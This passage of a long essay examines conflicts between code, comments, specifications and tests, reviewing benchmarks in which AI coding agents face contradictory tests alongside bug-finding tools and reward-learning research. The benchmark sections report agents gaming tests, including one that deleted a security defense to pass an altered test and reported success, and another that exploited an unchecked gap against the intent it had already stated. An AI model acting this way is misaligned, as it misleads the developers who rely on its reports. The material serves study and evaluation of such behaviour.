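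The loosest instructions made two demands that no program could meet together, so "cheating" is too harsh a word for a model that met one of them by passing the tests. The high rate under the second wording is stronger evidence of cheating because the specification was then the only stated goal, though the model still got a report of failed tests after each attempt. GPT-5's drop to 1% shows that it could recognize the conflict and would usually follow the specification once it was clearly told that the specification took priority over the tests.

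An unclear ranking can't explain the SWE-bench results, because the strict wording was already in place. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under that wording, compared with 66% under looser wording. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 50% and 55%.

Part of the explanation may be that these agents had no real way to stop. The instructions asked them to stop, but the setup made them continue for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by requesting human intervention, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

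### Results for 2026 models

*ALEval* ran the 103 conflicting contest problems on six models released in 2026, with up to five attempts at each.

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1.9% |

The write-up doesn't include the instructions the models received, so GPT-5.4's 80.6% doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become worse since GPT-5. The gap between models in the same experiment is more informative. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but ability can hardly explain a range from 2% to 92% among six leading models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating in its own evaluation, and attributes the differences largely to how developers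 train their models.

After each pass, ALEval asked the model whether it had "reward hacked", a term for gaming the measure of success. Models admitted it in 263 of 267 cases. ALEval takes this as a sign that the models were confused about the task and weren't trying to deceive. An admission after a leading question is weak evidence of confusion, since a model could knowingly break the rules and still answer honestly when asked.

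The problem also persists on realistic repair tasks. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradicted the description. One task required an agent to preserve a defense against session fixation, an attack in which someone takes over a user's login session. The altered test could pass only without the defense, so the agent deleted the defense and reported that all tests passed.

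### Finding the contradiction before the agent starts

Biyani and Dvijotham built SpecGuard to find such contradictions before an agent touches the code. It treats the task description as the authority and assumes that the tests and the existing code may be wrong. One of their examples is a Django task that asks for years with four digits, so that year 1 appears as 0001. The altered test expects 001. SpecGuard works in three steps:

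1. A model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended rule as a small program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Here the rule adds zeros until the year has four digits.
2. The model separately translates the test's demand, "001", into Lean.
3. The model connects the two by running the rule on year 1, and Lean checks that the result, "0001", differs from what the test demands.

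If the check succeeds, Lean has proved that no implementation f can satisfy both translations:

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f))

The proof is reliable only if the translations are faithful. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 of these proofs by hand and judged the translations faithful in 52. In one of the others, the connecting code reported a conflict without checking what the test required.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57% of the contradictions. The same model detected 60% when the researchers simply asked it to judge each task, but it wrongly passed the other 40% as sound. SpecGuard wrongly passed only 8% and reported that it couldn't decide about the remaining 35%.

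For some tasks that was the right answer, because the description didn't cover what the test checked. One SymPy task concerned the size of a matrix made by joining others, but the altered test changed an entry in a matrix multiplication from 6 to 8. Biyani and Dvijotham found that 51 of their 349 altered tests concerned behavior the description never specified.

They had altered the tests in the same way as Zhong and colleagues, so the claim that every pass on ImpossibleBench violates the specification is probably too strong. An agent that made the SymPy test pass would still be wrong, since 8 isn't the correct product, but it would be violating the rules of arithmetic rather than anything written in the task.

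### Which statement of intent counts

The expected values in tests also state intent, so ImpossibleBench presents two conflicting statements of intent. Its designers decided in advance that the description outranks the tests, which was fair because they had corrupted the tests. In a real project, though, a test may be newer and more precise than the description.

The wrong choice can look plausible, as it did in another Django task in ImpossibleBench, which involved replacing an outdated setting, db, with a new one, database. The altered test required the value of db to win when a user had set both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and defended it as backward compatibility, and a second model monitoring for cheating accepted the argument. Developers do sometimes keep old behavior for this reason, as in Torvalds's rule against breaking user programs. But the test's name included "non_deprecated_keys_preferred",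 so a careful reader could have noticed that the expected value contradicted what the test was meant to check.

Other researchers trust the program over its specification. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) uses a working program as the reference for evaluating tests that agents write from a specification. If a sentence in the specification conflicts with the program's output, the reviewer records a fault in the specification. In Turner's terms, this treats the specification as a theory of the program, whereas in SpecGuard the description governs the program. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers can't tell from either text which one they should make.

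Tests aren't always good statements of intent, either. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which studied agents rebuilding existing applications, warns that a compliant agent will implement whatever standard it receives, "including a measurement error". An agent that writes its own tests can also put the same misunderstanding of a request into both the code and the test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents sequences of 20 coding requests and checked the results with hidden tests from the projects' developers. The agents tended to submit work once it passed their own tests, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake.

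### When the written standard is incomplete

Eiffel Software, the company behind Meyer's language, acknowledges in *Design by Contract and Assertions* that expressing what software should do "proves to be quite difficult itself". Even Turner's formula for the greatest common divisor is incomplete. It requires any answer the program gives to be right but doesn't require the program to give one, so a program that ran forever without producing output would satisfy it.

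An agent can also use a gap like this against the person who wrote the instructions. *Why do models task game* describes an agent that had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. A script on the agent's machine compared the new charts with the old ones, but the automatic checks that decided whether to merge the change did not make that comparison.

Early in one run, DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the charts should stay the same. Later it found a shortcut that met the time limit but left only 7.7% of the output matching. It then wrote, "The instructions don't explicitly say the output must match", and marked the work as ready. The researchers saw this kind of behavior in only 2 of 77 runs. Even so, the model went against an intention it had already worked out while following the wording of the instructions, so trusting stated intent can't just mean following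 the text literally.

### Who may change the standard

Defenders of stated intent can accept all of this and reply that only someone entitled to change a faulty standard should do so. A shopper who suspects that his wife would prefer margarine can call her, but he shouldn't rewrite the list. Likewise, a developer or agent who doubts a specification should report the problem and let whoever is responsible for the specification decide.

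Meyer's rules for contracts follow this pattern. If most callers have to handle the same special case themselves, Meyer recommends renegotiating the contract so that the routine handles it. But a programmer who writes a new version of a routine for existing callers may only ask less of them or promise them more, because they agreed to the original terms. AI developers have tried to settle who may give a model orders by using an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system and user messages above text that tools return.

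ImpossibleBench put this reply into practice by letting models request human intervention, which worked well for GPT-5 and o3. It also takes time, because someone has to review every task that is held back. If people held back only the tasks where SpecGuard, using GPT-5.6 Sol, found a contradiction, they would catch 57% of the bad tasks and wrongly delay 6% of the good ones. If they also held back every task SpecGuard couldn't decide, they would catch about 92% of the bad tasks but delay roughly 24% of the good ones.

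The reply is less helpful when the person entitled to set the standard has already changed it without updating the comment. Mozilla's developers had stopped requiring the cache lock but left the old requirement in a comment. An agent that restored the lock to respect their authority would have overruled them. In that case, the code was better evidence of what they wanted.

It can also be unclear who gets to decide. The task description and the test that contradicts it may come from different maintainers, neither of whom is in charge of the other. An agent can report the conflict, but it can't tell from the two texts whose decision should stand.

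Sometimes there is nobody to ask. The author of a ten-year-old comment may have left the project, and an agent working overnight may be unable to reach its user. The agent then has to estimate what the responsible person would decide. A written goal is imperfect evidence of that, and behavior this person has accepted for years is evidence too, even if it contradicts the text.

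## The case for treating both as evidence

A developer who can't reach whoever wrote a comment can still compare it with the code. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues compared this to catching a lie. If two witnesses contradict each other, an investigator knows that at least one account is false without knowing what happened.

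People who treat both the comment and the code as evidence check a third source before deciding which to believe. That source might be the code that calls the function, the version history, or a developer who knows the program. Some tools, such as DocPrism, report a mismatch and leave the user to work out whether the comment or the code is wrong.

### Who said that both are probably wrong

The best-known warning against picking a side too quickly is the saying that if code and comments disagree, "both are probably wrong". Bentley credited it to Norm Schryer of Bell Labs in the September 1985 column *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, but warned readers that the name beside a rule usually belonged to whoever had sent it in, even if that person had credited someone else. Schryer therefore probably passed the saying on, but may not have invented it.

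By April 1989 people were repeating the saying without attribution. David Keppel had seen it in somebody's message signature and asked whether anyone wanted to claim it. Goodenough (1989) replied in *Who's cutesy?* with only a joke about never commenting assembly code. Better evidence of its origin came decades later, in the mailing list post *Code/comment Ratios Style*, where Linderman (2025) recalled that Schryer "used to say" it. An undated C style guide, *Comments*, also credits Schryer, but it adds little because its author may have taken the name from Bentley's column.

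The saying is stronger than the view that either the comment or the code could be wrong. In a 2011 exchange on a Python mailing list, Gregory Ewing wrote that when the two don't match, a programmer should find out which one is wrong and fix it. Finney (2011), in *The worth of comments*, replied that Ewing had left out a common case, in which both are wrong, and called it "the one that I bet on". It is sensible to suspect both, because a developer who neglected the comment may have neglected the code too. Whether both are *probably* wrong depends on how often each is wrong, as a short calculation can show.

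### How iComment turns a comment into a rule

iComment, the tool that found the two lock comments in Linux and Mozilla, uses the rest of the program as its third source. It first has to turn an English comment into a rule that a program can check:

1. It looks for comments that contain a topic word, such as "lock", together with a word that often appears near it, such as "hold" or "acquire". This leaves out comments like "file locking error".
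2. It chooses the form of the rule with a decision tree, a series of questions that the software learned from comments the researchers had labeled by hand. The questions cover, for instance, whether the comment is inside or outside a function, and whether it states a condition.
3. It fills in the names. For a comment above a function, it takes the function's name from the code that follows and the lock's name from the object of the sentence. A "not" in the main clause reverses the rule.

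From "Caller must hold instance lock!" the tool can produce the rule that code must claim the instance lock before entering reset_hardware.

Tan and colleagues labeled 543 comments by hand in a little over two hours. iComment then extracted 1,832 rules from Linux, Mozilla, Wine (which runs Windows programs on Unix) and the Apache web server. On labeled comments kept out of training, it classified 91% to 100% of lock comments correctly, depending on the program.

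### Letting the callers decide

Once it has a rule, iComment follows the possible paths through the program and counts the places that obey the rule and the places that break it. If more than about 80% obey, it treats the comment as correct and each violation as a likely bug. Otherwise it suspects the comment, but it reports a bad comment only if more than about 75% of the places break the rule. Users can change both thresholds. For a function with ten callers, they work like this:

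| Callers that obey the comment | Callers that break it | What iComment reports |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | A likely bug in the one caller |
| 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| 2 | 8 | A likely bad comment |

Tan and colleagues deliberately made the tool quicker to blame comments than code, because code has usually gone through testing.

These thresholds don't work well for functions with few callers, including two of the paper's own examples. At least one of the two calls to reset_hardware lacks the lock, so at most half obey the comment. If iComment counts each place once, it should either report nothing or label the comment as wrong. In pci_seq_start, the only loop takes no lock, so it violates the comment. Both comments were right, so the count could not have given the researchers the correct labels, but they also examined every report by hand.

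Tan and colleagues argue that comments can expose a bug even when every caller makes the same mistake, because the callers are consistent with each other but contradict the comment. The comment does reveal the mismatch, but if no caller follows it, the thresholds point to a bad comment, so a person would still have to recognize the bug.

### What iComment found

iComment reported 98 mismatches. The researchers judged 60 of them to be real and the other 38 to be false alarms, which arose mainly because the tool lost track of what a pointer referred to or misread the comment. They classified the 60 real mismatches as 33 bugs and 27 bad comments. Developers had confirmed 12 of the bugs and 7 of the bad comments, and the other 41 reports were still waiting for an answer. For about two-thirds of the cases, then, the label depends on the judgment of researchers who didn't work on the programs.

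The split was very different for the two kinds of rule:

| What the comment was about | Bugs | Bad comments |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 31 | 12 |
| Which functions may call which, and in what order | 2 | 15 |

A developer who knew only the topic of a comment should therefore have suspected the code if the comment concerned a lock, and the comment if it concerned function calls. One possible reason is that a missing lock rarely causes a visible failure, so the bug survives testing, whereas a forbidden call may fail soon enough for someone to fix it. The second row has only 17 cases, but it suggests that using one threshold for every kind of comment ignores useful evidence.

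The developers' replies often explained a mismatch by its history. According to a comment in one Linux disk driver, callers were responsible for locking, but one function called the code without a lock. The developers agreed that this was a bug and said the call was there "for mostly historical reasons". In a Linux file system, the code went through a chain of records without taking the lock that a comment required. The developers said the comment was left over from the original version. They could tell whether the code or the comment was out of date because they knew what had changed.

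### Rules inferred from code alone

Engler and colleagues had earlier looked for bugs without using comments. They treated code as a record of what its programmer believed. Some of these beliefs can be inferred with certainty. For example, if code uses the data that a pointer refers to, the programmer must have believed that the pointer wasn't null. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer named `card` was null and, if it was, printed an error message that used data from `card`. A tool can report this contradiction after seeing it once.

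Another Linux driver used a pointer named tty and checked only afterward whether it was null. Either the check was unnecessary or the earlier use was dangerous. Here, too, the contradiction shows that something is wrong without showing which line to change.

Other beliefs are only likely. If a call to lock is followed by a call to unlock once, the pairing may be a coincidence, but if it happens 999 times out of 1,000, the exception is probably a bug. Engler and colleagues rank such cases with a standard statistic:

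z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of places checked, e is the number that follow the pattern, and p₀ is the share expected to follow it, usually 0.9. A higher z makes the exceptions more suspicious. It is about 10.4 for 999 out of 1,000, 3 for 99 out of 100, and 0 for 9 out of 10. iComment's threshold would mark the exception in the last case as a likely bug, but a z of 0 means the ten callers follow the pattern no more often than expected.

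The researchers sort the reports by z instead of setting a cutoff. A developer starts with the most suspicious and stops when too many turn out to be false alarms. They found hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD using this ranking and the check for direct contradictions.

Most functions don't have enough callers for this to work well. In *From Uncertainty to Belief* (2006), Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues examined five programs and found that the typical function in each had only two calls their analysis could use. So they combined behavior with other evidence, including functions' names.

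Their introductory example is three lines of code that open a file with fopen, read it with fread and close it with fclose. Suppose a tool knows nothing about these functions and has to work out which one hands over a resource and which one releases it. There are eight possible combinations. In one of them, fopen hands over the file, fread only uses it, and fclose releases it. The researchers score this combination by multiplying four numbers:

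0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.151

The 0.9 is high because the three lines contain no bug if this combination is right, and most code is correct. The other numbers are rough starting guesses about each function's role. Dividing by the total for all eight combinations gives this one a probability of about 48%. The next most likely combination, in which no function hands over or releases anything, gets 28%. Each further piece of code that uses fclose multiplies the product by another number, so the estimate becomes firmer as the tool analyzes more code.

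Kremenek and colleagues then tested whether names helped. On XNU, the core of Apple's Mac operating system, behavior and the starting guesses gave the right label 81.2% of the time. Adding ten name hints, such as "alloc" and "get", raised accuracy to 89.1%. Using names without the evidence from behavior was much worse for identifying the functions that hand over or release resources. A name is a short statement of intent, so this is close to a direct test of treating both intent and behavior as evidence. But the test covered only about 100 labels in one program, and programmers may name memory functions more consistently than they write comments.

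The model also allowed for cases where neither label fitted. Linux sometimes stores an error code where a pointer should be and uses a function called IS_ERR_PTR to check for it. The model assigned a 99% probability that this function fell outside its rules. The researchers then discovered the practice and updated their checker to handle it. A tool limited to two labels would have hidden the problem.

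### The odds that the comment is wrong

A simple version of this reasoning works for a single comment. Suppose that in some project 5% of comments are false and 2% of the corresponding code is wrong, and that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. These rates are invented for illustration. Ignoring cases in which both are wrong, a disagreement can arise in two ways:

- The comment is false and the code is right: 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049.
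- The code is wrong and the comment is right: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019.

The chance that the comment is at fault is the first number divided by the total:

P(comment at fault | disagreement) = 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.019) ≈ 0.72

So the comment is wrong in about 72% of disagreements, and a programmer who always trusted the code would usually be right. But if 10% of the code were wrong, as it might be in a new and poorly tested program, the comment would be wrong in only 32% of disagreements.

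Even if 72% of the comments that disagree with the code are wrong, a developer shouldn't delete them all, because the other 28% are correct warnings. Suppose that overlooking a missing lock does ten times as much harm as leaving a false comment in place. The expected harm from trusting the code is then 0.28 × 10 = 2.8, compared with 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 from trusting the comment. The developer should therefore investigate the code first, even though the comment is more likely to be wrong.

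At the same rates, Schryer's saying that "both are probably wrong" is too strong. If mistakes in comments and code are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of places, or about one disagreement in 70. Finney would probably object that the mistakes are related, because neglected code tends to have neglected comments. But even if every piece of faulty code also had a false comment, 100 places would contain five false comments, two of them beside faulty code, so both would be wrong in at most two disagreements out of five. The saying could be true only in a project where code is wrong more than half as often as comments, and mostly in the same places. It is still a useful reminder to check both the comment and the code, even after finding a mistake in one of them.

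### What the other callers add

Suppose the comment requires a lock and the developer has found one caller that doesn't take it. The function has nine other callers. If the requirement still holds, each should have a 98% chance of taking the lock, because code is wrong 2% of the time. If the requirement has lapsed, suppose half of them take the lock anyway for some other reason.

Before looking at the other callers, the odds that the code is at fault are 0.019 to 0.049, or about 0.39. Each caller that takes the lock multiplies these odds by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, and each caller that doesn't multiplies them by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The results for the three cases are:

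| Callers out of ten that obey | Chance that the code is at fault |
|---|---|
| 9 | 99.4% |
| 5 | Less than 0.01% |
| 2 | Less than 0.01% |

This calculation gives the same result as iComment in the first and last cases. When five callers follow the comment, iComment reports nothing, but by this calculation the comment is almost certainly wrong. If programmers forget the lock only 2% of the time, five of them are very unlikely to have forgotten it independently.

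The word "separately" matters because programmers copy code. Suppose one programmer forgot the lock and others copied that caller four times. The five violations then come from one mistake, and the four copies add no evidence. Without them, the odds that the code is at fault are 0.39 × 1.96⁵, or about 11 to 1. The chance that the code is at fault rises from less than 0.01% to about 92%, even though the ten callers are the same.

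Copying can also make a comment look more reliable than it is. If all nine callers that follow the comment in the first row are copies of one original, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the chance that the code is at fault drops from 99.4% to 43%. Kremenek and colleagues treat each call as evidence because they assume the programmer made a separate decision each time. In a program with a lot of copied code, that assumption makes the results look more certain than they are. The generated test in the shipping example was also this kind of copy.

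Old callers can be misleading even if nobody copied them. Programmers may have no reason to remove harmless locks after a requirement lapses. If 90% of callers still take the lock after it has become unnecessary, finding nine callers that take it raises the chance that the code is at fault only from 28% to 45%. A developer can learn more from callers written or revised after the suspected change, which can be found in the version history.

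### Stated goals as evidence of what a person wants

AI researchers have applied the same reasoning to systems that have to work out what a person wants. Programmers often give such a system its goal as a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the system tries to get the highest score. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted, which the system should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind, whereas the usual approach treats it as the definition of the goal.

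In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt and writes a reward function that works well there. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava, because the function contains no penalty for it.

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice is more likely to write a formula if it leads to behavior she would like *in the situations she tested*:

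P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃)

In this formula, w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote (so much for reaching the target, so much against grass), w\* is the set she really wants, and M̃ is the environment she tested. φ̃ describes what the robot does there when it follows her weights, such as how often it crosses grass. The product w\*ᵀφ̃ is therefore how good that behavior is by her real standards. The number β expresses how skilled she is at writing reward functions. The robot then works backward with Bayes' rule:

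P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) × P(w\*)

Suppose there are only two possibilities, equally likely at the start. Either Alice doesn't care about lava, or she would score a trip through it at −10. Her test maps had no lava, so both possibilities lead to the same behavior there and fit her formula equally well, and the chances remain 50:50. The robot therefore can't conclude from the missing lava penalty that lava is safe. If a shortcut through lava would gain 2 points in the first case and lose 10 in the second, its average value is −4, and the robot should go around.

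Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps, with no lava during training and 5% lava in the test. Their robot chose the route with the best worst-case score across the goals it considered plausible. It reliably avoided lava when it could identify each type of terrain. When it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, it still did better than a literal robot. Both robots did worse when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into grass, dirt and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The other robot did worse because it had to infer Alice's goals from the classifier's output instead of the raw readings, which made it harder to tell what her formula left uncertain.

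The approach also helps when two clues that used to agree no longer do. In another test, two sensors both detected the target during training, but later one of them misidentified lava as the target. Alice's formula relied on one sensor, although nothing in the training maps favored it over the other. The robot using inverse reward design went where both sensors reported the target.

Like Alice's formula, a comment can account only for the cases its author thought of. A comment written before a program used several threads is weak evidence about whether a function is safe to call from two threads at once, even if it was accurate at the time.

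However, a robot that cautiously avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a key part of the solution. They also acknowledge that their model assumes a simple pattern of independent errors and doesn't cover designers who keep making the same kind of mistake.

### Combining what people write with what they do

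Jeon, Milli and Dragan extended the approach in 2020 under the name reward-rational choice. They treat a demonstration, a correction or a written reward function as a choice among options, and assume people are more likely to choose options that serve their real goals. A system can then combine what a person wrote and what they did in one calculation.

Adding a source doesn't always add information. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), combining two sources reduces uncertainty when each rules out something the other leaves open. It adds that most kinds of data from the same environment seem to leave similar questions open, and suggests collecting data from several environments. For example, if Alice gave the robot a hundred demonstrations on maps without lava, the robot still couldn't infer what she thought about lava.

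The sources also have to be independent. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward function for each training environment and combines them. It assumes the designer writes each one independently of the others. A designer who forgets lava on the first map may well forget it on the rest, and the repeated omission would look like strong evidence, like the callers copied from one mistake.

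### When the sources conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what a system should do when evidence about a person's preferences conflicts. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always chooses cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, in which case her behavior is the better evidence of what she wants. Or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation, in which case her statement is the better evidence.

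Bayes' rule combines the two sources by multiplying:

p(θ\* | θ̃¹, θ̃²) ∝ p(θ\*) × p(θ̃¹ | θ\*) × p(θ̃² | θ\*)

Here θ\* is what Alice really wants, and θ̃¹ and θ̃² are the estimates from her words and her behavior. The formula is correct if the model accurately describes how each estimate arises. If it doesn't, for instance because it omits temptation, every possible θ\* may make at least one of the estimates very improbable. Bayes' rule then rescales these tiny probabilities to add up to 1, which can make a poor explanation look certain.

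Another of their examples shows how this can go wrong. An assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice:

| Price | Duration |
|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours |
| $2 | 5 hours |
| $6 | 2 hours |
| $9 | 1 hour |

Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant represents as −1 point per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she has usually chosen cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Suppose the assistant treats both as noisy measurements of her real preferences, each with a standard deviation of 1. Combining them in the standard way gives −5 per dollar and −5 per hour, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The assistant is now more confident than it would be with either source alone, even though the two sources conflict sharply. It books the $2 flight, which is not the best choice according to either source.

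Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a conflict like this should make the assistant less certain. It should allow that Alice may want anything from the cheapest flight to the shortest, and ask her before booking. A developer can treat a conflict between a comment and its code the same way. If the comment gives a list's limit as 100 entries and the code allows 1,000, there is no reason to choose the average, 550.

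Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates how an agent would behave if it followed each source, mixes the two behaviors in varying proportions, and works out which goals would explain each mixture. This produces a range of goals instead of one average. The researchers proved that following any goal in the range does at least as well, on average and by Alice's real standards, as following the worse of the two sources.

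That guarantee is of little use if both sources are bad. The researchers explored this in a small simulated kitchen. Cake and toast both require turning flour into dough first, but pasta requires the flour itself. One source strongly favors cake, the other strongly favors toast, and both mildly favor pasta. If one source is right, the agent should make dough and then wait, since it needs dough either way. But if one source is wrong about cake and the other is wrong about toast, Alice may want pasta, and making dough would use up the flour.

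In the toy kitchen, the basic method makes the dough, while a variant that allows each source to be wrong about different things saves the flour. The variant allows for the possibility, raised in Schryer's saying, that both sources are wrong, but it learns less from the points on which they agree. The researchers found no method that met all their requirements, and they tested the methods only in this kitchen.

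A coding agent can also make the changes that are correct whether the comment or the code is right. In the shipping example, the two disagree only about orders of exactly 50. The agent could reorganize the function, leave the charge for those orders as it is, and ask the shop about them.

### Instructions that bind

An instruction can bind someone as well as inform them, so treating it only as evidence seems to miss part of its purpose. Suppose Anscombe's shopper is 90% sure that his wife would prefer margarine, although she wrote "butter". If the list is only evidence of what she wants, he should buy margarine. But she may have written "butter" to settle the question, even when he thinks he knows better.

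Inverse reward design does not account for this, because it treats the written goal only as evidence of the real one. More recent work often makes the same simplification. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the stated reward as an approximation of the designer's true reward, and assumes that the true reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Under this model, a shopper who ignores the list and guesses correctly does just as well as one who follows it.

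Defenders of the evidence view could answer by counting obedience as part of the outcome. Perhaps the wife slightly prefers margarine but minds being overruled much more. The shopper should then follow the list unless he has very strong evidence against it. This handles many ordinary cases, but it doesn't answer the objection that the decision shouldn't be his. He still has to estimate how much she minds, and if he underestimates it, he will overrule her anyway.

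A better answer is for the agent to use the evidence only to interpret an instruction and notice when it may be out of date, and to leave any change to the person responsible. Asking the person already plays an important role in the work of both Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The agent can use the calculation to decide when a question is worth the interruption. If a comment has a 72% chance of being wrong, the agent should ask about it rather than delete it without telling anyone.

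Instructions also coordinate people who never talk to each other. "Caller must hold instance lock!" tells callers what to do and tells whoever maintains reset_hardware what they can rely on. Suppose an agent correctly concludes that the function doesn't need the lock today and removes the locking from one caller. If the maintainer later relies on the comment, as they are entitled to, and adds code that is safe only when every caller holds the lock, the program will have a bug.

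## How well tools find comments that contradict code

Large programs have too many comments to check by hand for contradictions with the code. iComment could handle only twelve forms of rule, but researchers have since built tools that try to check almost any comment on a function. Several score about 90% on standard benchmarks. But when other researchers ran one of these tools on 500 functions from real projects, it reported a problem in every one.

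### Checking edits and checking existing code

*Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes just-in-time detection from post hoc detection. A just-in-time tool checks a comment when a developer edits the code, before the edit enters the project, so it can compare the old code with the new. A post hoc tool checks code already in the project and has only the current version.

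In the Apache Ignite project, for example, the comment on a method called nodeIds described the array it returned. A developer then changed the method to return a Set. A just-in-time tool, which checks comments when code is edited, can detect that the edit removed the array the comment mentions. Many edits leave the comment true, however. In Alluxio, a developer changed the type of an argument named key, but the comment described only what the key was for.

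Knowing how the code was edited helps only if the comment was correct before the edit. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025) acknowledge in *Larger Is Not Always Better* that their just-in-time model assumes this. Such a tool is poorly suited to comments that were wrong from the start, like the one a programmer copied unchanged in QRCodegenerator. It also would not have checked the PSIProbe comment, because that comment went out of date without any edit to the code. Finding these comments requires a post hoc tool.

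### Earlier methods

@tComment, a post hoc tool from 2012, checked Java comments about null, the value that stands for "no object". It inferred from a method's documentation how the method should treat null, then ran randomly generated tests to see whether it did. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 48%, compared with 61% for iComment. It could check only documented behavior involving null values and related errors.

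Panthaplackel and colleagues covered more kinds of comment. They collected 40,688 examples from 1,518 Java projects and trained neural networks on 32,988 of them. Each network classified a comment as consistent or inconsistent, given either the current code or a marked-up edit of the code. Networks given only the current code classified 59% to 65% of the test examples correctly. Those given the edit reached about 78%, and adding hand-designed features raised this to about 82%.

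The researchers also tried a simple rule that flagged a comment if it shared a word with the deleted code. It was right 70% of the time, more often than any of their networks that weren't given the edit. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from information about what changed.

*DocChecker* (Dau, Guo and Bui, 2024) used a language model to detect inconsistencies between comments and code, with 72.3% accuracy. The model could also write a replacement comment.

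### Tools built on larger language models

In *Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model*, Rong, Yu and colleagues trained the open model CodeLLaMA to detect and rewrite incorrect comments, and called the result C4RLLaMA. *CCISolver* saves time by using a small model to screen every edit and a larger one to rewrite only the comments that the small model flags. Nguyen and colleagues' model, CARL-CCI, detects incorrect comments but does not rewrite them. It marks each part of an edit as added, deleted, replaced or kept, which helps it relate the comment to particular changes.

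Researchers usually score these tools by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real inconsistencies that a tool finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Tool | What it takes in | What it outputs | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4RLLaMA | A comment with its current code or with an edit | A verdict and, if needed, a new comment | 89% on current code, 91% on edits |
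| CCISolver | The old comment, the new code and the edit | A verdict and, if needed, a new comment | 86% on Panthaplackel's data, 90% on a cleaned version |
| CARL-CCI | The old comment and the marked-up edit | A verdict | 91% on Panthaplackel's data, 93% on the cleaned version |

The ranking of the top tools is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues report that CARL-CCI clearly beats C4RLLaMA, but the 85% score they use for C4RLLaMA matches the one from the rerun in the CCISolver paper. Rong and colleagues' own best result on the same dataset is 91.4%, slightly higher than CARL-CCI's 90.9%.

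Rewriting comments is harder than flagging them. Two researchers judged that CCISolver correctly repaired 65% of 150 false comments, compared with 59% for C4RLLaMA. In Rong and colleagues' own evaluation, C4RLLaMA's success rates in the two settings were 65.0% and 55.9%, though the rates are swapped between their abstract and their results section.

*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) presents a post hoc tool that needs no special training. It takes a function and its documentation, highlights the passages that conflict, and explains the conflict. When the researchers simply asked a language model to list inconsistencies, it flagged at least 90% of functions, often because the documentation omitted some detail of the code. Documentation is supposed to omit detail, so a developer would have little use for most of these reports.

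Telling the model to ignore omissions hardly helped. DocPrism instead has the model fill in a form with separate fields for documented behavior missing from the code, code that contradicts the documentation, and code the documentation doesn't mention. An ordinary program then deletes the entries for unmentioned code. On a test set of 52 functions, this reduced the share flagged from 98% to 14%.

Xu and colleagues then ran DocPrism on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects in four programming languages. It flagged 337. The researchers checked each one and judged that 211 had a real inconsistency, a precision of 63%. If they were right, at least about 11% of the functions had documentation that conflicted with the code. But usually one person judged each flagged function alone, after reading DocPrism's explanation, which may have made it easier to agree with the tool.

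The researchers didn't check the functions that DocPrism left unflagged in the large set, so they couldn't measure recall there. Their recall figure for the 52 functions is weak evidence because only about six of those were inconsistent. They report 71%, but their other figures imply that DocPrism found five of the six, or 83%.

### Why high benchmark scores can mislead

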